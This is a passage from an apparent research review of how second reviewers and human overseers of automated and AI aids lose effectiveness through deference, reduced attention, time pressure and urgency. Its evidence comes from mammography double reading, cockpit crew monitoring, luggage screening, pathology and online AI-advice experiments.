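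*Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a later Berlin study, attributes the reviewers' loss of effort to how little that effort seemed to achieve. When reviewers can see that the first person's work is almost perfect, another check rarely changes the result, and nobody can easily tell how much the reviewer contributed. Blinding removes the ongoing evidence that the colleague is reliable, but it would probably work less well between people who have shared a control room for years, since each already knows how careful the other is.

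In the 2023 study, the first checker was a robot. The researchers had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. Others received boards on which a robot arm appeared to have marked the defects in red, and they had to find any it had missed. The robot did not actually inspect the boards, and the researchers controlled the marks. Every defect on the first 240 boards was marked, but five defects on the last 80 were not.

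Students working with the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while students working alone found 4.2, so those with the robot missed about twice as many. The robot group had not obviously searched less. The images were blurred except where the participant moved a small window over them, which let the researchers measure how much of each board a person uncovered and for how long. During the first three quarters of the session, before the robot missed anything, the two groups did not differ detectably on either measure. Across the whole session, both groups uncovered around 90% of each image, and both said they had put in a lot of effort.

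The researchers suggest that students with the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. They compare this with a study of experienced pilots, in which most looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. If they are right, tracking which readings a reviewer opened will not detect this loss of attention.

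The result could have causes other than loafing. For 240 boards, students with the robot had every defect marked for them, so they got far less practice at finding defects than students working alone. The red marks may also have drawn their attention away from the rest of the board. The result is statistically fragile too, because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

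If the students left the robot's correct marks in place, each student and robot together still found about 22 of the 24 defects in the last block, compared with an average of about 19 per block for students working alone. So a pair can find more defects than one person working alone, even when the second reviewer is much worse than usual at catching the first checker's misses.

### When a mammogram reader can see a colleague's opinion

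In the chemical-plant experiments people looked less, and the robot study suggests that people can look without noticing. Neither is deference, because these people had no contrary judgement to give up. Breast screening comes closer to testing deference, because the second reviewer examines the same X-ray images as the first and records an opinion that researchers can compare with the first reviewer's.

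In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group arbitrates. The software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second by showing only the word "Entered". *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compares second readers who could see the first opinion with those who were blinded to it, using records of 1,119,191 women from 43 screening centres. About a third of the readings were blinded.

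When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, unblinded second readers agreed 74.7% of the time and blinded ones 69.8%. When the first reader saw no need for recall, second readers in both groups recalled about 2.3% of the women. Unblinded second readers thus seem to have deferred to a colleague who wanted a recall. They do not seem to have slackened after a colleague had cleared the images, since they would then have recalled fewer of these women than the blinded readers did.

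When the two readers agree, the case usually skips arbitration. Among women whom the first reader wanted to recall, the second reader disagreed 5.6 percentage points less often when they could see the first reader's opinion. First readers in the unblinded group recommended recall for 39,407 women, so if seeing that opinion explains the whole difference, it prevented about 2,200 disagreements that a third person could have considered.

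Blinding second readers had a small effect on patients. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women with blinded second readers and 4.16% with unblinded ones. They found cancer in 0.88% of women in the blinded group and 0.86% in the unblinded group, which is not a clear difference. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer in the blinded group and 20.6% in the unblinded group, so blinding was associated with slightly fewer false alarms.

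Some of the gap in recall between blinded and unblinded second readers probably reflects differences between centres, since nobody randomised the readings. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was going to be blinded, although first readers never have an earlier opinion to see. Their gap was more than half as large as the second readers' gap. But Cooper and colleagues found a similar difference in recall at six centres that used both methods, so the type of centre is less likely to explain everything.

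The higher agreement looks like deference, but Cooper and colleagues recorded only decisions, so they could not tell whether second readers had deferred or been persuaded. A second reader who knows that a colleague saw something may examine the images again and become convinced, which would be a biased judgement but still the reader's own. Another may think the images look normal and recommend recall anyway because the colleague is usually right. In both cases, the second opinion contains less independent information than it appears to.

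More experienced readers seem to have more influence. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 cases from a Scottish service where the first reader's opinion is hidden from the second reader unless they choose to see it. Second readers agreed more often when the first reader was more experienced than they were, and less often when the first reader was less experienced. For four of the ten readers the team could compare, agreement with the same colleagues also depended on who read first, which should not happen if both read independently.

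Deference to experience is a plausible explanation, but the service did not record who had chosen to look at the first opinion. The 81 pairs also came from only 11 readers, so a few individuals could have produced much of the pattern. De Vries and colleagues found no link between a pair's level of agreement and how many cancers it detected, although many pairs had read too few cases to give a reliable estimate. They suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers to learn. That may be good training, but disagreement is most useful from a second reader, and new readers are the least likely to disagree.

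Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2020) reviewed the evidence in *Double reading in breast cancer screening* and concluded that whether blinding helps also depends on how disagreements are handled. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch comparison in which the programme recalled every woman whose readers disagreed. Blinded reading found 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for unblinded reading, but it led to more recalls (3.3% of women compared with 2.9%) and more false alarms. In England, where disagreements go to a third opinion before recall, blinding was associated with fewer recalls.

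The Dutch result suggests a different kind of influence. Under the Dutch rule, a second reader can change the outcome only by recalling a woman the first reader cleared. If unblinded second readers caused the lower recall rate, they must have been less willing to contradict a colleague who saw nothing wrong. The English readers showed no sign of this. The Dutch first readers may also have behaved differently in the two conditions, so it remains unclear from the comparison in which direction first readers usually influence second readers.

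A blinded second reader can find cancers that the first reader misses. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome*, followed 99,013 Dutch screenings with blinded double reading. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and the second readers' additional recalls led to another 82 (13% more). The second readers also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer, or between six and seven for each extra cancer found.

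Those 616 cancers may not be what a lone reader would have found. Sian Taylor-Phillips's team, writing about a different screening study, warned that a single reader might not perform like a first reader on a team, according to Radiology Business. Like the nurses who checked first in the 2026 trial, a first reader who relies on the next person could miss cancers they would catch alone, and the second reader would get credit for finding them.

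### When the first operator outranks the reviewer

Unlike mammogram readers, who work separately and can disagree by clicking a button, the pilot who is not flying has to tell a colleague, often a superior, that something is wrong, and may have only seconds to do it. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how these warnings fail. It covered 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had found that the crew's actions caused or contributed to the accident.

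The NTSB identified 302 errors in these 37 accidents, and 70 of them were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, investigators had listed the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident. First officers, who rank below the captain, were responsible for 54 of the failures, partly because the captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, which left the first officer to monitor.

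The study is useful for showing which errors got past the second person in flights that ended in accidents. Its figures cannot show how often monitoring fails on ordinary flights, because when a first officer speaks up and the captain corrects the error, there is usually no accident to investigate.

The finding that 84% of the accidents involved poor monitoring or challenging also combines two different failures. The NTSB wrote that it could not determine whether the monitoring pilot had failed to notice an error or had noticed it and failed to challenge it. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1994) to the US aviation regulator, it explained that a lapse in attention or reasoning rarely leaves a trace in the wreckage. The finding therefore does not show that 84% of the accidents involved deference.

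The NTSB linked a failure to monitor or challenge to at least 28 of the 51 errors in tactical decisions (55%), such as continuing an approach that the crew should have abandoned. It did so for 11 of 73 procedural errors (15%), such as leaving out a required checklist. Deference could explain the difference, since challenging a decision to continue an approach, unlike pointing out a forgotten checklist, means questioning the captain's judgement. But the highest percentage, 13 of 19 (68%), was for errors such as descending too early. A pilot can spot many of these on an instrument without disputing anyone's judgement, so poor monitoring, or a mistaken belief that both pilots shared, may explain them better.

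The NTSB gives several reasons why a first officer may find it hard to challenge a captain's decision. The first officer has to be confident that the decision is wrong and may worry that speaking up will look like a challenge to the captain's authority. Failures to act, which accounted for 20 of the 28 unchallenged tactical errors, are even harder to challenge. A captain who should abandon a landing may have many seconds to do so, and the first officer has no single clear moment to speak and can keep waiting in the hope that the captain is about to correct the problem. In one accident, the captain failed to work out how far the remaining fuel would take the aircraft, and the first officer did not voice his concern in time.

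Colleagues who don't know each other may find it even harder to speak up. In 7 of the 16 accidents with records of how long the crew had flown together, the captain and first officer were on their first flight together. The NTSB estimated from four airlines' schedules that this would be true of only about 3% to 11% of flights. A 1986 NASA simulator experiment also found that crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors. But in the Berlin experiments, experience with a reliable partner led reviewers to check less. Working together for longer may make it easier to speak up and also make checking seem less necessary.

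Individual accidents sometimes show more clearly which failure occurred. After an airliner hit trees while approaching Hartford, Connecticut, in 1995, the NTSB found that the first officer would have been better able to notice the problem and alert the captain if he had monitored the approach on the instruments. Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues cite the accident in their study of inadequate monitoring. The first officer's failure was that he looked too little, so encouraging him to be more assertive would not have helped much unless he had also watched the instruments.

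The 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, which killed 37 people, looks more like a case of deference. The aircraft met a sudden change in wind direction, and the captain gave the first officer an incorrect order. According to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the first officer did not question it, although the principles of cockpit teamwork required him to. We cannot tell from his silence whether he knew the order was wrong. He may have trusted the captain's judgement over his own, or he may not have had time to form one.

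## What does time pressure do to people checking an automated aid?

Lack of time may explain the first officer's silence at Charlotte. Researchers have studied how time pressure affects checking, but almost always with one person and an automated aid. They shorten the time the person has to accept or reject the aid's advice and measure what changes. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that puts a second human reviewer under deadlines of different lengths. The one-person experiments are still useful because the person, like a second reviewer, must decide whether to accept an answer that is already on the screen.

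A deadline can affect a person checking an automated aid in three ways. They may use fewer cues, as when a supervisor opens one meter reading instead of four. They may follow the aid more often, whatever the readings show. They may also judge less accurately, even on the readings they do open. Using fewer cues and judging less accurately nearly always make results worse, but following the aid more often can improve them if the aid is better than the person. This is one reason experiments on time pressure seem to disagree.

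### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

Suppose a person follows the aid on a share *c* of cases, regardless of whether it is right, and judges the other cases alone. If the aid is right on a share *r* of cases and the person is right on a share *h* of the cases they judge alone, then:

overall accuracy = *c·r* + (1 − *c*)·*h*

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

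| | Plenty of time | Short deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's accuracy (*r*) | 95% | 95% |
| Share of cases where the person follows the aid (*c*) | 50% | 90% |
| Person's own accuracy (*h*) | 85% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 92.5% |
| Person's own mistakes, as a share of all cases | 7.5% | 3% |
| Aid's errors that pass because the person follows it, as a share of all cases | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Share of the aid's errors that the person catches | 42.5% | 7% |

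The deadline makes this person a much worse judge, yet overall accuracy goes up because the person relies on the aid for most cases, and the aid is right 95% of the time. The person makes fewer mistakes of their own but lets more of the aid's mistakes through. The last row is the one that matters for a reviewer. A person catches an error by the aid only by judging the case alone and getting it right, so if the cases the aid gets wrong are no harder for people than the rest, the catch rate is (1 − *c*)·*h*. An organisation that counted only total errors would see an improvement, although its reviewer had almost stopped catching the aid's errors.

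In both columns, the aid would do better with nobody checking it. A person who is less accurate than the aid is worth keeping only if the aid's errors are much more serious than the ones the person adds, or if the person can tell which cases the aid is likely to get wrong. The formula leaves out the second possibility because it assumes people follow the aid regardless.

The gain also disappears with a less accurate aid. If the aid is right only 70% of the time and the person behaves in the same two ways, the deadline lowers overall accuracy from 77.5% to 70%. With these invented numbers, the deadline helps only if the aid is right more than about 89% of the time.

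### When people lean on the aid

Rice and Keller (2009) reported a similar pattern, according to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013). People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply with it and did as well as the aid or better. Someone who always follows the aid can only match its accuracy, so any real improvement on it would mean that people under time pressure still overruled it in some cases where it was wrong.

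Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) also varied how reliable the aid was in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*. Their participants looked for targets in a simulated drone mission, and those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid. Time pressure improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable, as the formula predicts. The worse results with the unreliable aid could come from following bad advice, hurried judgement or both.

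Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could be used to stop people relying too little on good aids. That might suit a lone operator whose only goal is to get as many cases right as possible. It would suit a reviewer poorly, because a reviewer's main job is to find the few cases that the aid and the first operator got wrong.

Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when they were easy to spot. People are already accurate on easy targets, so they gain little by deferring to an aid. The same is true of a supervisor who can see at a glance that a line's load is normal.

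People can also keep complying with an aid after the time pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students did two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had worked under time pressure in the first session went on complying in the second, even when they had enough time to overrule the aid. Because the aid was so accurate, this did not hurt their results. But it suggests that people who have learned to work without checking may not start checking again as soon as they have more time.

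Using an aid more does not always mean accepting its answers. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart (2009) studied people planning simulated military strikes with an optional automated tool. They used the tool significantly more often when time was short, but how they solved the problem did not change significantly.

### Looking at less, and seeing less

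A luggage-screening experiment from Berlin shows the other two effects more directly, because the researchers could track how much of each image people examined. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave novices either 5 or 10 seconds to search an X-ray image of each bag for guns and knives. Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it through a small movable window, much as in the robot experiment. For half of the bags, an aid first indicated whether it had detected a threat.

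The 45 people in the analysis judged 90.4% of the bags correctly when they had 10 seconds and 83.7% when they had 5 seconds. Most of the loss came from missed weapons, as accuracy fell 9.4 percentage points on bags that contained a weapon and 4.0 points on harmless ones.

When a bag contained no weapon, people with less time uncovered less of the image before calling the bag safe. When there was a weapon, they uncovered about as much of the image as people with more time, but they moved faster and missed more weapons. However, Rieger and colleagues told participants that running out of time would count as answering "no threat", so some of the extra misses may be bags that people never finished searching. Unfinished checks would also count as approval in a control room where a switch opened automatically unless the supervisor objected in time.

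People with less time also depended more on their expectations. The researchers placed 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. People who had 5 seconds were 4.8 points less accurate when the weapon was outside that quarter, while those who had 10 seconds were equally accurate wherever the weapon was. If the same is true of hurried supervisors, they will check the line the operator has just named and be more likely to miss an overload on the line next to it.

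Time pressure did not make these participants depend more on the aid. Rieger and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments used much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. They also point out that their aid was right only 85% of the time, compared with 88.3% for people working without it, so it made sense not to rely on it too much. The second explanation fits the 10-second group better than the 5-second group, whose overall accuracy had dropped slightly below the aid's. People under a deadline may not notice that their own judgement has become less accurate than the aid's.

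The aid also led people to search less. On harmless bags, they stopped earlier with its advice than when they worked alone, with or without the tighter time limit. It is hard to tell how much this harms detection when the aid misses a weapon, because that happened only twice for each participant.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Most of these participants were novices or students, and professionals might cope better. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 people who work with tissue samples, almost all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first did this alone, then repeated it with the same images two weeks later, with an AI aid's estimate on the screen. Both times, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

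*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) presents further analysis of the same experiment. It is explicitly an extension of the earlier paper and uses the same 28 experts and 560 AI-aided estimates, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence, not a study and its replication.

Experts relied on the AI more with the countdown, but automation bias was no more frequent. These results are consistent because the researchers measured reliance and bias differently.

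Reliance measures how far an expert's estimate moved from the one they made alone towards the AI's. A score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its estimate. In the 2026 paper, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The 2024 paper reports 0.49 and 0.55. The two papers' figures may differ slightly because the later analysis left out cases where all three estimates were identical.

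The researchers counted an estimate as automation bias only if it moved from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side after wrong advice. A sample needs at least 25% tumour cells for a certain kind of DNA sequencing, so an error across that threshold could affect a patient's treatment. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, or about 7% in each condition.

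For example, suppose the true figure is 40%, an expert working alone estimates 45%, and the AI estimates 20%. An expert who moves 0.48 of the way towards the AI's estimate ends up at 33%, and one who moves 0.54 of the way ends up at 31.5%. The second expert relied more on bad advice, but neither estimate fell below the 25% line, so neither counts as automation bias. The extra reliance changes the count only when the estimate lands close to the line. If the expert had first estimated 32% and the AI 18%, the same two shifts would give 25.3% and 24.4%, and only the second would count.

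Nineteen cases in each condition are also too few to show that the frequency stayed the same. Even if all the estimates were independent, the data would be consistent with a change of up to about four percentage points in either direction.

The 7% is a share of all the AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was on the right side of the threshold or the expert had already been wrong alone. Experts who were right alone must have switched at a higher rate than that when the AI was wrong.

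Overall, the aid seems to have reduced the harm from the countdown.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone, in percentage points | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with the AI aid, in percentage points | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Reliance on the AI (2026 paper) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right answers lost after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |

On average, experts with the aid and the countdown made more accurate estimates than experts with neither. But at the 25% threshold, slightly more of their classifications changed for the worse than for the better. After good advice, they corrected 29 that they had got wrong alone, and after bad advice they got 38 wrong that they had got right alone.

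Both results need some caution because no group repeated the task without the AI. Experts who estimate the same image twice will sometimes give answers on different sides of the line even without the AI, and they may also improve with practice. It is also uncertain whether the countdown made experts less accurate when they worked alone, since the p-value of 0.045 comes from a one-sided test.

Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. When experts switched to a wrong answer, their average error was 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. They did not test this difference statistically, and it could easily be due to chance, since the errors varied widely and there were only 19 cases in each condition. The rise in reliance across all the estimates is stronger evidence that the countdown changed how experts used the AI.

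More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which is mildly encouraging for organisations that use senior staff as reviewers. But the countdown may not resemble the pressure pathologists face at work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this pressure usually comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a time limit on each one.

### Does it matter when the advice arrives?

The pathologists had judged each image two weeks before they saw the AI's advice. In most workplaces the advice comes just before or just after people look, and the timing seems to change how a deadline affects them.

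Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect luggage X-rays. In their first experiment, the aid gave advice before people inspected the image, and the shorter limit worsened performance whether or not they had an aid. In the second, the advice came after people had inspected the image but before their final decision, and the shorter limit worsened performance only for people without an aid.

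Advice that arrives afterwards may help because people who lacked time to search properly can fall back on it. This protects overall performance but does not mean they catch more of the aid's errors. Unlike in Rice and Keller's work, time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one has in mind, may also explain the effect of timing. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier experiments in which people with less time stayed closer to the first answer they saw or gave. In one, led by Rastogi, people saw an AI prediction first, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, led by Cao, people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were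 more likely to switch from their own answer to the AI's.

This seems to conflict with Rieger and Manzey's second experiment, where people apparently made good use of advice that came after their own inspection. The results may differ because the deadlines cut short different steps. Rieger and Manzey limited the time for inspecting the image, which could leave people unsure and ready to accept help. A person who has formed a clear answer and then has little time to reconsider may keep it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, also note that in Cao's work time pressure could raise or lower reliance, depending on the task and when the pressure was added.

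Swaroop and colleagues tested both orders. Participants recruited online chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. The researchers defined overreliance as giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or inferior.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, two with timers on the screen and two without. The table shows results for those who always saw the advice first and those who always saw it after giving their own answer. The accuracy score gives half a point for an inferior medicine.

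| When the advice came | Timers | Accuracy score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the person's own answer | No | 0.74 | 48 | 51% |
| Before the person's own answer | Yes | 0.72 | 39 | 56% |
| After the person's own answer | No | 0.75 | 65 | 37% |
| After the person's own answer | Yes | 0.75 | 56 | 42% |

The rise in overreliance from 51% to 56% was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were gone, just as the students kept complying with the aid in their second session. The blocks without timers were therefore an imperfect baseline.

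In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave 316 new participants a single 20-minute block, with timers either throughout or not at all. This time, overreliance rose significantly with the timers when advice came first (p = 0.008). Among people with timers, those who saw the advice first were faster than those who saw it after answering and copied more of the AI's poor recommendations, but the two groups had similar overall accuracy. The advice-first group must therefore have made up for the copied errors elsewhere, most likely by accepting more of the good advice. A manager who looked only at speed and accuracy would prefer to show the advice first and would not notice that more of the AI's errors were getting through.

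The overreliance figures probably exaggerate how often people accept advice that is plainly wrong. Half of the AI's poor recommendations were acceptable medicines, so a person could check that the medicine worked without noticing that another was better. The figures also include people who reached the same poor answer on their own.

The blocks were the same length with or without timers. When a puzzle's recommended 60 seconds ran out, the clock turned red and kept counting, but nothing else happened. The timers were therefore closer to an instruction to hurry than to a hard deadline. The experiment suggests that people may check an aid less carefully because they feel hurried, even when they could take longer.

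### Better displays do not replace time

A more transparent aid might make up for a shorter deadline if people accept bad advice because they cannot see how the aid reached it. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* with people assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the vehicle an aid recommended.

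With less time, people used the aid less accurately and felt a heavier workload. They used a more transparent aid more accurately and trusted it more, but transparency did not reduce the harm done by the shorter deadline. A clearer display seems worth having at either speed, but an organisation should not expect it to make up for halving the time, since people also need time to read an explanation.

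Mastrianni and colleagues compared different displays by giving 35 surgeons, doctors and other clinicians 12 simulated emergencies involving injured children. The clinicians had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, they had no AI support. In others, they saw a display that brought together the important patient information, either on its own or followed by a recommendation.

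Clinicians were more likely to make the right decision with both the information and the recommendation than with no support, even though some recommendations were wrong. The information alone brought no clear improvement. But the two displays did not differ significantly, so we can't conclude that the recommendation made the difference. Neither display slowed decisions.

The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already reached a first decision. Some liked using it to check their own thinking, while others thought it lacked nuance and might bias them. The experiment shows that an AI aid can help experts who are short of time, but it doesn't show how time pressure affected their checking, because every case had a time limit. Clinicians could also make more correct decisions overall while accepting more of the wrong recommendations, as in the invented example.

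### Adding a second person under the same deadline

The Berlin experiments with partners in a simulated chemical plant come closest to testing two people under time pressure. But everyone had the same five seconds to open a reading, so they cannot show whether a tighter limit would make partners reduce their effort more.

In the invented example, one person with plenty of time catches 42.5% of the aid's errors, and two such people would together catch about 67% if their misses are unrelated. Under the short deadline, each catches 7%, and together they catch about 14%. The second person adds roughly 24 percentage points when there is time and only 6 or 7 when there is not. If the first person is hurried but the second has plenty of time, the pair catches about 47%. A second reviewer may therefore add least when an organisation most wants one, unless that reviewer has enough time.

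These figures are probably optimistic, because a deadline could make the two people's misses more alike. If both look first where they expect the problem to be, both will skip the same readings. A supervisor who hears the operator's conclusion before looking may also stay closer to it when time is short, as people did with early AI predictions in Rastogi's experiment. Participants in that experiment weren't responding to a colleague, though, and people may treat a colleague's conclusion differently from an aid's output.

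Some reviewers would also be more likely than others to overrely on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who did so in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too, with or without a timer. An organisation could use practice cases with planted errors to identify these people before choosing its reviewers. It would need to run the test at realistic speed, since someone who checks carefully when they have plenty of time may not do so under a deadline.

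Whether a deadline is short enough to cause these problems depends on the check. The luggage, pathology and vehicle experiments set limits of 4.5 to 25 seconds, while the supervisor in the grid example has two minutes. Two minutes is ample for reading one meter already on the wall. It may be far too little for finding out whether a sensor is faulty, in which case the supervisor is under as much pressure as a screener with five seconds to check a bag.

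## Do instructions about urgency or care change how reviewers check?

An organisation can change what it tells a reviewer without changing how long the reviewer has. Suppose the supervisor in the grid example always has two minutes to approve a disconnection. The control room could hurry the supervisor with a banner marked "urgent", or emphasise the stakes with a message that a mistake could black out a hospital. It could also order the supervisor to check the meters, warn that the AI aid is sometimes wrong, or hold the supervisor accountable by asking for a justification afterwards.

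Only the banner gives the supervisor a reason to stop looking sooner, though people often call all five of these "pressure". The other four give reasons to look harder, which helps only if the supervisor looks in the right place and believes what the meters show. Real messages also mix the two kinds of reason, since "urgent" can mean that time is short, that the decision matters, or both.

### Why people who hurry settle for less evidence

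The clearest evidence about telling people to hurry comes from laboratory decisions that take less than a second. In an experiment reported in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, 32 people watched a display of moving dots and judged whether some of them were drifting left or right. The researchers kept the difficulty constant but told people in some blocks to "try to decide as fast as possible" and in others to be as accurate as possible. When told to be fast, people took 22% less time on average (650 milliseconds instead of 832), and their accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.2%.

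The loss of accuracy can be larger. In a similar experiment in *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, people were 98% accurate when they prioritized accuracy and 90% accurate when they prioritized speed. When they prioritized speed, they responded about a tenth of a second faster but made errors five times as often.

The usual explanation, which *Fast and slow errors* sets out, is that people gather evidence until their certainty reaches a threshold, then decide. When pressed for speed, they use a lower threshold. Researchers cannot see this threshold directly, but they can estimate it from people's speed and accuracy. For the memory task in *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory*, the estimated threshold was about half as high when people were hurrying (0.08 compared with 0.17, on the model's own scale).

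A simplified version shows what this could mean for a supervisor. Suppose the supervisor takes one reading after another, and each points to the right answer with probability *p*. The supervisor stops as soon as one answer leads the other by *k* readings. Then:

chance of being right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

In this formula, the supervisor decides when to stop and has no deadline. An instruction to hurry works by lowering *k*. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that each reading favors the correct answer 60% of the time. In the last two rows, the supervisor has already heard the operator's answer and counts it as one reading.

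| | Stops at a lead of 4 | Stops at a lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Readings taken, on average (no answer heard) | 13 | 4 |
| Supervisor is right, having heard no answer | 84% | 69% |
| Supervisor is right, having heard a wrong answer | 73% | 42% |
| Supervisor is right, having heard a right answer | 90% | 88% |

Without priming, hurrying lowers this supervisor's accuracy by 15 percentage points. After a wrong answer from the operator, it lowers accuracy by 31 points, because the one reading borrowed from the operator counts for more when two readings are enough to decide. When the operator is right, as is usual, hurrying lowers accuracy by almost nothing, so a count of total errors would again hide most of the harm.

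The reliability of each reading also matters. If each one is right 90% of the time, a supervisor who has heard no answer is right about 99% of the time even at a lead of 2. An instruction to hurry should therefore do little harm when one glance at a meter settles the question, and much more when the readings are ambiguous.

Hurrying may also make people get less out of each piece of evidence, but this is less certain. Model estimates in *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning* suggested that it does, but only early in training. *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* found strong evidence that instructions changed the threshold and did not change the quality of the evidence. If hurrying has this effect, a log of the readings a supervisor opened would not show all of the harm.

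These tasks involved no colleague, no AI aid and nothing to look up, so they are much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The closest evidence with an AI aid comes from Swaroop and colleagues. When the AI's advice came first, timers led people to copy more of its poor advice, even though the timers never cut anyone off.

### An experiment on urgency and self-confidence

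Shajari, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied urgency in *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself*, with 30 computing students and the arcade game Pac-Man. An AI agent played the game and stopped roughly every 50 steps to ask the student for a direction. Students could take as long as they liked to answer in one five-minute round, but in the other the agent ignored any answer that took more than five seconds. The five-second limit was a real constraint as well as a signal to hurry, and the person advised the AI, which reverses the usual roles.

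Fifteen students started with the unlimited round and fifteen with the five-second round. Afterwards, 10 of the first group and 11 of the second said they trusted the agent. But 8 of the second group agreed that their self-confidence had decreased, compared with none of the first group.

A gap of 8 to 0 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), even with so few people. However, every student played both rounds before answering the questions, so the gap compares the order of the rounds, not urgency with no urgency. The result suggests that people cope better with a time limit after some unhurried practice, which is how Shajari and colleagues interpret it.

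The finding about trust is much weaker. Ten of the 15 students in one group trusted the agent, compared with 11 of 15 in the other. With groups this small, the true gap could be around 30 percentage points in either direction, so the experiment cannot show that urgency leaves trust unchanged. Trust rose in both groups over the session, from 20% of all students to 70%, but students rated their trust in AI agents in general before the game and in this particular agent afterwards.

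Participants in the experiment didn't have to find errors, so it isn't evidence that hurried reviewers miss more of them. It does give a reason to measure reviewers' confidence. A reviewer who has lost confidence might defer more readily to an operator or an aid, but they might also ask for help or take longer.

### Higher stakes bring more effort but not better checking

Making a decision matter more to hasty reviewers may slow them down without helping them catch errors. In two experiments with AI advice, people took longer when they had more to lose, but they did not become better at rejecting wrong advice.

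In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People first judged each review alone, then saw the AI's advice and confirmed or changed their answer. For eight reviews, a correct answer earned 50 US cents. For another eight, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. For the last eight, people earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

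When people could lose money, they spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. They seemed slightly less likely to stick to a correct judgement when the AI disagreed. The drop was about 6% when the AI gave no explanation and 8% when a chatbot had written one. These drops could be noise, because there was no drop when the AI highlighted the words behind its advice, and pressure did not predict this measure in the statistical models.

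The task itself may explain why the extra effort did not help. People can barely tell these reviews apart, typically getting about 55% right, and the AI's advice on the selected reviews was right exactly half the time. More time is of little use when there is so little to go on. Higher stakes might do more good when a supervisor has working meters to check.

People took about 30 seconds per review when there was no clock and about 20 seconds when a clock gave them a 30-second limit. They hurried more than the limit required, which suggests that a visible clock works partly as an instruction to be quick.

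The task in *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) gave people more to find. They diagnosed a made-up bone disease by looking for at least two symptoms in pictures of block-shaped creatures. They judged 40 pictures alone, then the same 40 with an AI aid that was wrong about 12. The analysis included 52 people. One group was told that the disease was mild and that poor accuracy could cost them a £1.50 bonus. The other was told that it was life-threatening, saw a warning on the screen and could lose £4.50.

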